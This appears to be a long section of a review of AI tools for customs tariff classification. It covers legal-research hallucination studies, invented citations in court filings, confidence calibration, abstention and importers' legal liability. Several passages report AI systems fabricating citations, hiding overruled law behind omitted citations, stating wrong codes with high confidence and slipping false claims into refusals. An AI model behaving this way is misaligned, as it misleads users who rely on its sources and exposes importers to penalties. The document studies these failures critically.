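Magesh and colleagues judge an answer by its correctness (whether it is true and relevant) and its groundedness (whether the sources it cites support it). Suppose a model classifies the 1.75 mm PLA filament under 3916.90 and cites Note 8 to Chapter 39. The code is correct and the note is real, but the note defines tubes, pipes and hoses, so Magesh and colleagues would call the answer misgrounded. If the model had cited nothing, they would call it ungrounded.

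Exact-match accuracy doesn't measure the reasons given for a code, but an importer may have to defend the code to customs, and citing Note 8 wouldn't help.

Zhang and colleagues' worked example seems to contain an invented citation. Their system puts a phone screen film in 3919.90 and, according to the paper, cites text from the Chapter 39 notes confirming that printing on the film does not change its classification. The Chapter 39 notes have no such provision. The rule is in Note 2 to Section VII, which puts many printed plastics in Chapter 49 but exempts heading 39.19. The code is still right if the film is self-adhesive.

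### The 2024 test of legal research tools

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues tested it alongside two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three retrieve legal documents before answering.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not choose questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. However, they had already tried one of the questions, and they reworded some during the test. Eighty of the questions were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were on points that vary by place or have changed over time. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

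Three people with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4%. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
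|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers, as the last column, calculated from the others, shows. GPT-4, without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three. With 202 questions, the 95% range is about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include something false.

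The 17% and 33% cover much more than fabricated citations, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes them as fabrication rates. Magesh and colleagues print ten of Westlaw's errors, and nine concern real cases or statutes. In several, Westlaw gave the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, its answer was that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the United States Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do. Only the tenth involves an invented source, a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. Checking that each source exists would have missed most of these errors.

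Some errors involved law that was no longer in force. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the decision that had struck it down. Westlaw sometimes relied on overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag, which would keep readers from seeing that the answer relied on overruled law.

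### Later tests

Magesh and colleagues published the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, but they tested products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and both companies have since released other tools. Nobody appears to have published results for the same 202 questions on current products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes such evaluations as slow to appear and limited to particular tools at one point in time.

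*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, is the nearest thing to a retest. It has 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state's unemployment insurance law has a certain provision. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. These scores are not hallucination rates and do not show whether the products have improved since 2024.

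Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, with 596 false positives, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that existed. An export control tool that missed entries as Lexis+ AI did would often report that no entry covers a controlled item. Both tools' scores may be somewhat too low because the government lawyers who compiled the answer key had missed some provisions. Correcting the key raised the score of a third system, built by researchers, from 83% to 92%, but Afane and colleagues did not recalculate the commercial tools' scores.

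*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search program and model on European data protection law and a national civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search did best, but 20.1% of its answers on data protection had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The figure was 36.2% when GPT-5 used a search program that matched meaning instead of keywords.

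These answers were long, which explains how a low error rate per claim can still spoil many answers. If each of $m$ claims has an independent probability $p$ of being unsupported, the chance of at least one in the answer is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With keyword search, 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were unsupported or contradicted, and its answers averaged 17.9 claims. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one such claim, which is close to the measured 20.1%. A written justification for a tariff code is also a chain of claims, and one false claim may be enough to change the code.

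The figures for the civil code are less reliable. For the same system, 8.3% of answers had an unsupported or contradicted claim, but a narrower measure that counts only contradicted claims gives 16.6%. The second figure can't be higher than the first if both follow the stated definitions.

Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on hand-written questions with a false premise, whereas the tools in the 2024 test were most accurate on questions of that type. In customs, such a question might be "Which ruling puts PLA filament in heading 3907?" It is safer to ask which heading covers the filament and whether any ruling supports that classification.

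Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that was invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The results do not cover the models of late 2026, but they show that newer models do not always make fewer of these errors.

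### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

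The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives quarterly figures for 2026 of 462, 435, 376 and 117, the last with more than a month of the quarter left. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. But if cases are assigned to quarters by their own dates, the database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, about 250 more than it held in mid-December 2025. Charlotin probably found many of these additional cases later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

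Sanctions in individual cases have often been a few thousand dollars. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) records a Mississippi case in which the lawyer had to pay $4,000 and take a course on AI-generated citations, and the client had to pay $1,000. Another lawyer told a court that he had relied on LexisNexis's promise of accuracy, but the court fined him $3,500 and ordered him to inform the bar (LLRX, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026). In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel (beSpacific, *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, 2026).

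None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases could come from a hundred thousand such filings or from many millions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only matters that reached a court decision, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed or that the parties corrected quietly. It also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. A rise in the count could mean that models got worse, that more people used them, or that judges checked more carefully.

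Scientific papers are easier to audit because researchers can check every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

### Customs and trade cases

The United States Court of International Trade, which hears disputes over customs classification, appears not to have sanctioned anyone for an invented citation in any published case, but several of its judges have issued orders on AI. Judge Stephen Vaden issued the first on 8 June 2023. It was partly about confidentiality, since a lawyer might type a company's secrets into a chatbot, according to International Trade Insights' *Federal Court Issues Order on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Judge Restani's *Order on Artificial Intelligence* requires lawyers to name the program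 they used and identify the text it helped to draft. Judge Choe-Groves's *Standing Order on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* also mentions reliability and lawyers' duty not to misrepresent the law.

The lack of sanctions is weak evidence of how often models invent customs rulings. Few classifications end in litigation, and a broker's working notes are not public. A made-up ruling number could stay in a company's files for years until an auditor asked for the ruling.

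### What automatic checks can fix

Retrieval reduces invented codes and rulings by giving the model real ones to copy. The model can still copy the wrong one or misinterpret it, so a separate check is useful.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can do that checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022, then added older AI-written summaries of cases. An agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were right.

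GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in the free case-law database also cause false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as false 65.9% of the test's 132 genuine citations that were missing from the database, while GPT-5, which looked elsewhere, flagged 25.0%.

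Tariff codes are easier to check than rulings because the tariff is a single public list. If the software has the right edition, any code missing from it is invalid. A ruling's absence from a database is weaker evidence that the ruling was invented, since the database may be incomplete.

Software can also compare quotations with the official text word for word, which catches invented wording but not false paraphrases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief. After the other side pointed out that the brief contained made-up quotations, his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

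A model can quote a rule accurately and still classify an item wrongly. If it puts the PLA filament in 3907.70, it can quote the subheading correctly but leave out the heading's restriction to primary forms. A program that checks only the quotation will not detect the error. Zhang and colleagues' system, which quotes the notes verbatim, misclassified the filament.

Even an accurate, relevant quotation can fail to support the code if a product fact is wrong, for example, if the phone film is not self-adhesive. A reviewer therefore needs the full text of the heading, all the notes that apply to it and the source of each product fact, as well as the passages the model quoted.

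## Confidence, calibration and abstaining

A reviewer who checks a code against the full heading, the notes and the source of each product fact repeats much of the work of classifying the item. A company with thousands of shipments will want to check only the doubtful classifications, so it needs a system that identifies them. The system can attach a confidence score to each code or abstain, which means giving no code and passing the item to a person.

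A wrong code does more harm when the system reports it with high confidence. Suppose a system puts the PLA filament in 3907.70. If it reports 98% confidence, the importer's software will probably file the code, and the error will recur with every shipment until someone notices. If it reports 55%, a broker spends a few minutes checking the heading and finds that it covers only plastics "in primary forms", which excludes filament. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a language model's wrong answer may still be useful if it is hesitant but can be actively harmful if it is confident.

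### A thousand items

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 items and gets 80% of them right. The importer files the 600 codes with the highest confidence and sends the other 400 items to a broker. If 95% of the codes filed are right, the importer files 30 wrong codes without noticing. Since 570 of the system's 800 correct codes are among those filed, only 230 of the 400 items sent to the broker (57.5%) have correct codes.

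If the confidence scores carried no information, the 600 would be no better than a random selection, and 80% of each group would be right.

| Confidence score | Errors filed unseen (of 600) | Errors sent to the broker (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 200 |
| Useful, as above | 30 | 170 |
| No information | 120 | 80 |

The broker reviews 400 items in every case, but the useless score lets through four times as many errors as the useful one.

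The importer can also change the share of items filed automatically, which researchers call coverage. If 98% of the 300 most confident codes were right, filing only those would let through 6 errors but leave 700 items to review. Filing everything would let through all 200 errors. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little without the coverage, since a tool that abstains on most items can reach high accuracy on the rest.

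### Calibration

To sort items, a score only has to be higher for right codes than for wrong ones. Calibration is a stricter requirement: of the codes to which a system gives 90% confidence, 90% should be right. Suppose the system in the example states 98% for the first group and 90% for the second:

| Items | Average stated confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
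| 400 | 90% | 57.5% | 32.5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ items, an average stated confidence of $\bar p_b$ and a share correct of $\bar y_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b| = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 32.5 = 14.8 \text{ points}.$$

The result depends on how the researcher groups the items, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

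The gap between stated confidence and accuracy matters when an importer uses the stated confidence to decide which codes to review. Suppose a review costs $10 and always finds the right code, and a wrong code costs $300 on average. Filing without review is cheaper when $(1-p) \times 300 < 10$, where $p$ is the chance that the code is right, so the importer files anything above about 97% without review. That includes the first group, which has a stated confidence of 98% and so an expected loss of $6 per item. Because only 95% of its codes are right, the expected loss is actually $15, and reviewing those items would have been cheaper.

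A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful, though. A system that stated 80% for every item in the example would have an ECE of zero but give the importer no way to choose which ones to review. The Brier score partly solves this. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A system that stated 80% for every item would get 0.160, while one that stated the two groups' true accuracies, 95% and 57.5%, would get 0.126.

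ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly, and it would have scored about 0.143 by stating that figure every time, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

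Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test. None of the questions required applying a legal text, and a tariff has thousands of options instead of four, so the scores are weak evidence of how these models would perform when assigning codes.

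### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This can be done with any commercial model, but the stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether the code is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In the models it examined, one pattern of internal activity tracked whether the answer was right and another tracked stated confidence, and the two were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean identical). The models therefore contained information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence barely reflected.

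The nearest evidence from a legal task is the British export control test, in which ChatGPT-4o stated high confidence even on the ambiguous projects.

A second signal is the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the digits gives the probability of the whole code:

$$P(\text{code}) = \prod_{t} P(\text{digit}_t \mid \text{description, earlier digits}).$$

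Many commercial services don't reveal these numbers. The numbers may also be less informative when a model reasons at length first, since the code then mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written down.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which one does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on the other, so a vendor who advertises "calibrated confidence" should specify which one it tested.

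Neither signal is reliable when a description resembles the wrong category. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains that a model classifying computer code can be confidently wrong because it relies on surface features that usually go with a label. A model could easily make the same mistake with the PLA filament, because the wording of subheading 3907.70 matches the material exactly.

Repeated runs are a third source of confidence estimates, but a system can make the same mistake in every run, as the voting experiment on shop listings suggested. An importer who treats the same code in nine runs out of ten as 90% confidence may therefore be overconfident. Varying the wording of the description between runs might reveal more uncertainty than repeating it exactly.

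Agreement between different models should be stronger evidence if their errors differ. The two Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' system often gave the same code, but the published counts show only that between 54% and 83% of those shared codes were correct. The larger model scored 64% overall, so agreement may not have indicated higher accuracy.

Finally, a separate checker can estimate the chance that an answer is wrong. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six such checkers on 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work, which people had already marked as passing or failing. Each checker returned a failure probability and by default flagged anything at 0.50 or above. With that default, a checker that gave every failure 0.40 and every pass 0.10 would flag nothing, even though its scores separated the two groups perfectly. Saha recommends choosing the threshold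 on some labelled examples and measuring its performance on others. A customs broker could do the same with past entries whose codes an expert had confirmed.

These checkers are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. They might suit a step such as choosing among ten shortlisted headings, although there seems to be no published test of one on tariff codes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them by a score that rewards calibration. The formula that Artificial Analysis publishes for each question is

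$$50 \times \left(1 + c - (p-c)^2\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the chosen answer and $c$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50%. The formula averages over every possible threshold for passing a question on. An importer uses only one threshold, so a model with a good average could still do badly at the 97% in the earlier example.

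### Confidence scores on tariff codes

Kim and colleagues, who trained small models on container descriptions from the port of Busan, also tested whether the models' digit probabilities predicted errors. Their best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched the answer key's six-digit code for 71.6% of about 4,670 test descriptions. The code matched 90% of the time when the model's confidence at the subheading level was 99% or more, 80% when it was between 95% and 99%, and 37% when it was below 50%.

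The signal is therefore informative, but it is not the chance that the code is right. Each probability covers one digit, on the assumption that the earlier digits are correct. For one container of "DOWSIL(TM) PMX-1507 FLUID", a silicone product, the model gave only 50% to the second digit, which completes the chapter number. It chose the wrong chapter and then gave at least 97% to each remaining digit. The last digit got 99%, but the product of all six probabilities is about 47%.

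Kim and colleagues also tried keeping only the reliable part of a code. If a digit's probability fell below a threshold, the program cut the code back to the last complete level before that digit. For example, if the fifth digit fell below the threshold, the program kept only the four-digit heading.

| Threshold | Codes cut short | The level removed was wrong | The level removed was right |
|---|---|---|---|
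| 0.9 | 2,362 | 869 | 1,413 |
| 0.8 | 1,859 | 814 | 929 |
| 0.6 | 1,017 | 508 | 360 |
| 0.4 | 244 | 130 | 46 |

In the remaining cases, such as 149 at the 0.6 threshold, the part that the program kept was already wrong.

Kim and colleagues favour a threshold of 0.6 because it gives the largest difference between useful and needless cuts. This counts an error caught and a needless cut equally, but a wrong declaration usually costs more than an unnecessary review. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 catches 306 more errors and adds 569 needless cuts, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a needless cut. Raising it again to 0.9 catches only 55 more errors and adds 484 needless cuts, almost nine for each extra error caught.

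These results, like the study's accuracy scores, measure agreement with Gemini 2.5 Flash, not with customs. Kim and colleagues also compared the thresholds on the test data itself, so 0.6 may not be the best choice for new containers.

Other tariff systems attach confidence scores without publishing such a test. Zhang and colleagues' system gives a score with each of its three candidate codes, but the paper doesn't report how often codes with a given score are right. The customs software company Zonos labels scores of 75% to 100% "high confidence" and 10% to 24% "low confidence" in its description of Zonos Classify, the tool that Judy tested. No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for any of these bands.

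Zonos bases the score on entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible codes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one code has all the probability and highest when every code is equally likely. A model that gives nearly all the probability to a wrong code therefore has low entropy too.

A user can also enter the first digits of a code, which the tool then treats as correct. Zonos' *How it works* gives the example of entering 62, after which the score covers only digits three to six. Chapter 62 is for clothing that isn't knitted, so if someone entered 62 for a knitted T-shirt, the tool could report high confidence in a code from the wrong chapter.

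### How often current models guess

Tests of factual recall give the most recent figures on whether models abstain when they should. *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, asks questions on many professional and academic subjects and lets the model decline to answer. The company reports a "hallucination rate":

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}.$$

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the rate as how often the model guesses incorrectly when it does not know the answer. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right.

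Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also at 50%, so the newer model guesses more often when it can't answer correctly. These figures are not directly comparable with earlier rates because they come from the autumn version of the test, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the easiest questions and the public ones and corrected faulty ones.

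The following table converts three of the rates into shares of all questions, because a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy of the Gemini models. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are estimates. They assume that its overall score of 48 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a formula that fits both Gemini models.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among questions answered |
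|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | about 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 probably answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but it also gave several times as many wrong answers. An importer who checked every answer might still prefer it because it would leave fewer questions unanswered, while Gemini 4 Argon might better suit an importer who filed every answer without review.

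Abstaining can also reduce errors without losing any correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama described 30.0% falsely and Gemma 58.7%. Llama declined to describe most of the remaining subjects, while Gemma declined hardly any. Other models declined about half of the questions, which would leave a broker with a lot of work.

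These tests measure memory, and *AA-Omniscience* allows no search tools. In classification, a model may have the whole tariff in front of it and still have to judge which heading applies. A model that guesses at obscure facts might be careful when an item's description lacks a needed measurement, or the reverse. Abstaining therefore has to be tested on classification itself. Exact-match accuracy can't do that, because it scores both abstentions and wrong codes as zero.

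### Missing facts and unclear law

A low confidence score doesn't show why a classification is uncertain, and the right next step depends on the reason. The seller of the phone screen film can say whether it is self-adhesive, and the answer may settle the heading. But the importer of an electronic speed controller could supply every detail of its circuit and still not know whether it is a motor part or a power converter. Zhang and colleagues counted 83 such borderline listings in their audit, 13% of the test. Resolving a real dispute about the rules takes an official ruling, or at least an expert's decision about which reading to defend.

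A model can also be uncertain because it lacks information that is available elsewhere. Someone who knows the DOWSIL brand, or has the datasheet, can tell that the fluid is a silicone. A system could look up the name before asking the importer.

The digit at which a model's confidence drops helps identify the missing fact. When a description in Kim and colleagues' test listed only Pirelli tyres, the model's confidence stayed at 99% through the heading and fell to 33% at the fifth digit, which depends on the type of vehicle. A system could respond to that drop by asking about the vehicle. For "NECKBONES", confidence fell to 38% at the fourth digit, where the species matters. The low confidence was justified because the description didn't name an animal.

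Kim and colleagues present three such cases, each paired with a clearer description under the same code. The paired descriptions are of different shipments, so they differ in more than the missing fact. A stronger test would delete one deciding fact from each of several complete descriptions, then check whether confidence fell at the right digit and recovered when the fact was restored. It should also include items whose classification is disputed even with complete facts, to see whether the system could distinguish that kind of doubt from doubt caused by missing facts.

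Some commercial tools already prompt users for facts. Zonos Classify returns no code when confidence is below a minimum set by the user, and it requests more product information. That is the right response to a vague description but not to a dispute over the law. Thomson Reuters describes a tool, Smart HS, that presents questions and lists "known" product characteristics separately from "assumed" ones, which the user can correct. Thomson Reuters has separate statuses for products that the tool can't finish classifying. These include "Under Specified", which means the tool has not reached a specific item, and "Ambiguous", which means it has reached one but finds no rule to continue. The two statuses roughly separate vague descriptions from gaps in the tool's rules, although such a gap doesn't always mean that the law is disputed.

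A system that abstains can still mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. In 11 (17%) of the 64 refusals that researchers read, the model had added false information about related subjects. A customs system might similarly decline to choose a subheading for a shirt of unknown fibre but say that the chapter is certain, or cite a note that doesn't apply. The broker who receives the item should treat those remarks as unchecked too.

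## Human review and legal responsibility

Under customs and export law, the company moving the goods is normally responsible to the authorities for a wrong code, rather than the company that sold it the software. This applies whether the software files the code automatically or a broker approves it first.

### Penalties for a wrong code

Section 1484 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code requires American importers to use "reasonable care" when declaring a product's value, classification and duty rate. The same requirement applies whether the classification comes from an employee, a broker or a language model.

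Section 1592 of the U.S. Code penalises material false statements to customs that result from negligence, gross negligence or fraud, even if they cost the government nothing. Suppose an importer brings in PLA filament with a dutiable value of $100,000 and declares the wrong code. At the August 2025 duty rates given in the first section, and ignoring chapter 99, these are the maximum penalties:

| Code declared | Duty underpaid | Negligence | Gross negligence |
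|---|---|---|---|
| 3907.70, for PLA in primary forms | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| The line for racket strings | $3,400 | $6,800 | $13,600 |

If an error reduces the duty, the maximum penalty is twice the lost duty for negligence and four times for gross negligence, or the domestic value of the goods if that is lower. If the error doesn't affect the duty, the maximum is 20% of the dutiable value for negligence and 40% for gross negligence, which can be higher than the maximum for an error that reduces the duty. For fraud, the maximum is the full domestic value in both cases. The importer can ask CBP to reduce a penalty, but must pay any missing duty whether or not CBP imposes one.

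The law exempts clerical errors and mistakes of fact, unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. An electronic system that unintentionally repeats a clerical error does not create such a pattern. These exceptions probably give little protection to an importer who files codes chosen by a model. Wrongly believing that a phone film is self-adhesive may be a mistake of fact, but when a model classifies filament under 3907.70, the error is in applying the tariff.

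When a negligence case goes to court, the government has to prove only that the violation happened, and the importer then has to prove that negligence did not cause it. Grainger (2024), in *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies*, lists "The software told us" among the shortcuts that practitioners reported to him. That answer would be a weak defence unless the importer could show that it had tested the software and checked its answers.

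Importers also have a strong reason to look for their own mistakes. If an importer discloses a negligent or grossly negligent error before learning of a formal investigation, and pays the missing duty, the maximum penalty falls to the interest on that duty. At 7%, a year's interest on the $3,400 would be $238.

Exporters face penalties too. In January 2026, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Month in International Trade* (2026). Exyte's Shanghai affiliate had admitted causing transfers of about $2.8 million in goods to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the necessary licences. The summary does not attribute the violation to a wrong ECCN, but an exporter who relies on a wrong ECCN can conclude that no licence is needed and commit the same violation.

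Canada likewise holds importers responsible for the information they declare, although many use brokers to prepare it. In *Customs Duties*, Ferguson (2017), then Canada's auditor general, told a parliamentary committee that the border agency did not monitor brokers' performance and rarely suspended their licences over it. His office recommended that the agency consider making brokers and importers share liability. Shared liability would give brokers more reason to check the codes that software suggests.

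### The broker's licence and AI tools

In the United States, only a licensed customs broker may conduct "customs business" for someone else, as CBP restated in a 2023 ruling. Customs business includes classifying specific goods that a client plans to import. However, CBP noted in a 2022 ruling that it had consistently allowed unlicensed people to classify goods to six digits.

CBP applied the same limit to an AI tool in ruling HQ H350722, dated 16 January 2026. An unlicensed foreign company ran a platform that connected importers with brokers. Importers could enter facts such as a product's material and use, and the tool would suggest tariff codes. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, CBP held that suggesting six-digit codes was not customs business. Suggesting eight- or ten-digit codes would be customs business if the customer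 had engaged a broker through the platform, because the company would then be directing how to prepare the customs documents.

The ruling also covered the company's tool for extracting data from shipping documents. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, lists this extraction among the activities that require a license. Unlicensed companies may not decide what data appears on an entry, whether a person or a program extracts it.

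Diaz and Pirson (2026), in *Even AI Needs a License*, describe the boundary as a "human-brokers-only" line and conclude that AI cannot replace American brokers. Their conclusion goes further than the ruling they summarise, which concerns what an unlicensed company may do. The ruling does not stop a licensed broker from using a tool that assigns ten-digit tariff codes and taking responsibility for the result, or an importer from using one for its own goods.

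Errors can also occur in the six digits that an unlicensed tool is allowed to suggest. If a tool suggested 3907.70 for the filament, the heading, 3907, would already be wrong. A broker who accepted that suggestion and added the last four digits, the part that requires a license, would still have the wrong heading.

### How often people make mistakes

Reliable figures for human error are scarce. The best-known comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 2—Customs Duties*, which cites the border agency's finding that importers had misclassified about 20% of the goods it verified. The agency had chosen particular goods to verify, and if it chose ones it expected to be misclassified, the rate for all imports would be lower. Grainger nevertheless presents the figure as an estimate for all goods brought into Canada in 2015–16.

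The rate for all imports may be impossible to calculate from the records. In almost 75% of the records the auditors examined, the product description was too poor to show whether the code was right. Software that compares descriptions with declared codes would have the same problem.

The agency's targeted verifications in 2015–16 found $42 million in unpaid duty, about half of it due to misclassification. That half equals about 0.4% of the $5.4 billion Canada collected in duties that year, but it includes only the errors the agency found. Importers can also overpay, and Grainger's informants thought honest mistakes were about as likely to raise the duty as to lower it, although he recommends testing this. Such mistakes might balance out in the government's total revenue, but individual importers would still pay too much or too little.

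American enforcement figures are also hard to convert into an error rate, because the reviews behind them cover valuation and unpaid duties of every kind as well as classification. CBP completed 465 audits in the 2025 fiscal year and collected $235.5 million from them, about $506,000 per audit, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. It recovered nearly $26 billion more in the first nine months of that year by reviewing importers' entries, according to *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount*.

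Rates of disagreement between experts vary widely. Avalara's professionals disagreed with CBP on about a fifth of the products in Judy's test, while the specialist who rechecked the HSCodeComp answer key disagreed with colleagues on only 2%.

Authorities also change their own rulings. In *HQ 962586* (1999), the U.S. Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, modified or revoked four of its rulings on throttle cables. One of them, from 1994, had classified motorcycle throttle cables as engine parts. A classifier that gave this answer would have agreed with the official ruling in 1998 but been wrong a year later.

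The duty at stake in such disputes can be substantial. In 2026, a Korea Customs Service committee considered a membrane that holds silicon wafers in place during polishing. Herald Business (2026) reports that the committee classified it as a part of chip-making machinery, which is duty-free, instead of as a plastic product with a 6.5% duty. A person or model that chose the plastics code before that decision may have reasonably interpreted an unclear rule.

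### Whether checking takes as long as classifying

IAPS, which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a few export control questions, argues that a model is useful to BIS only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. It argues that no errors are acceptable, so a person must review the output of any model that makes mistakes. Checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so using such a model would save no work.

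If no error is acceptable, a model that matches licensing officers is good enough only if officers never make mistakes, and IAPS gives no error rate for them. A more workable standard is that the model should make no more errors than officers do. If both have a true error rate of 2% and make their mistakes independently, a test needs about 2,400 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the model's error rate is less than one percentage point higher than the officers'.

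The premise about effort depends on how the reviewer works. Suppose classifying an item from scratch takes $T$ minutes and checking the system's suggestions takes $C$ minutes. With probability $a$ the right code is among the suggestions. If it isn't, the reviewer notices and starts again. The average time is

$$C + (1-a)T,$$

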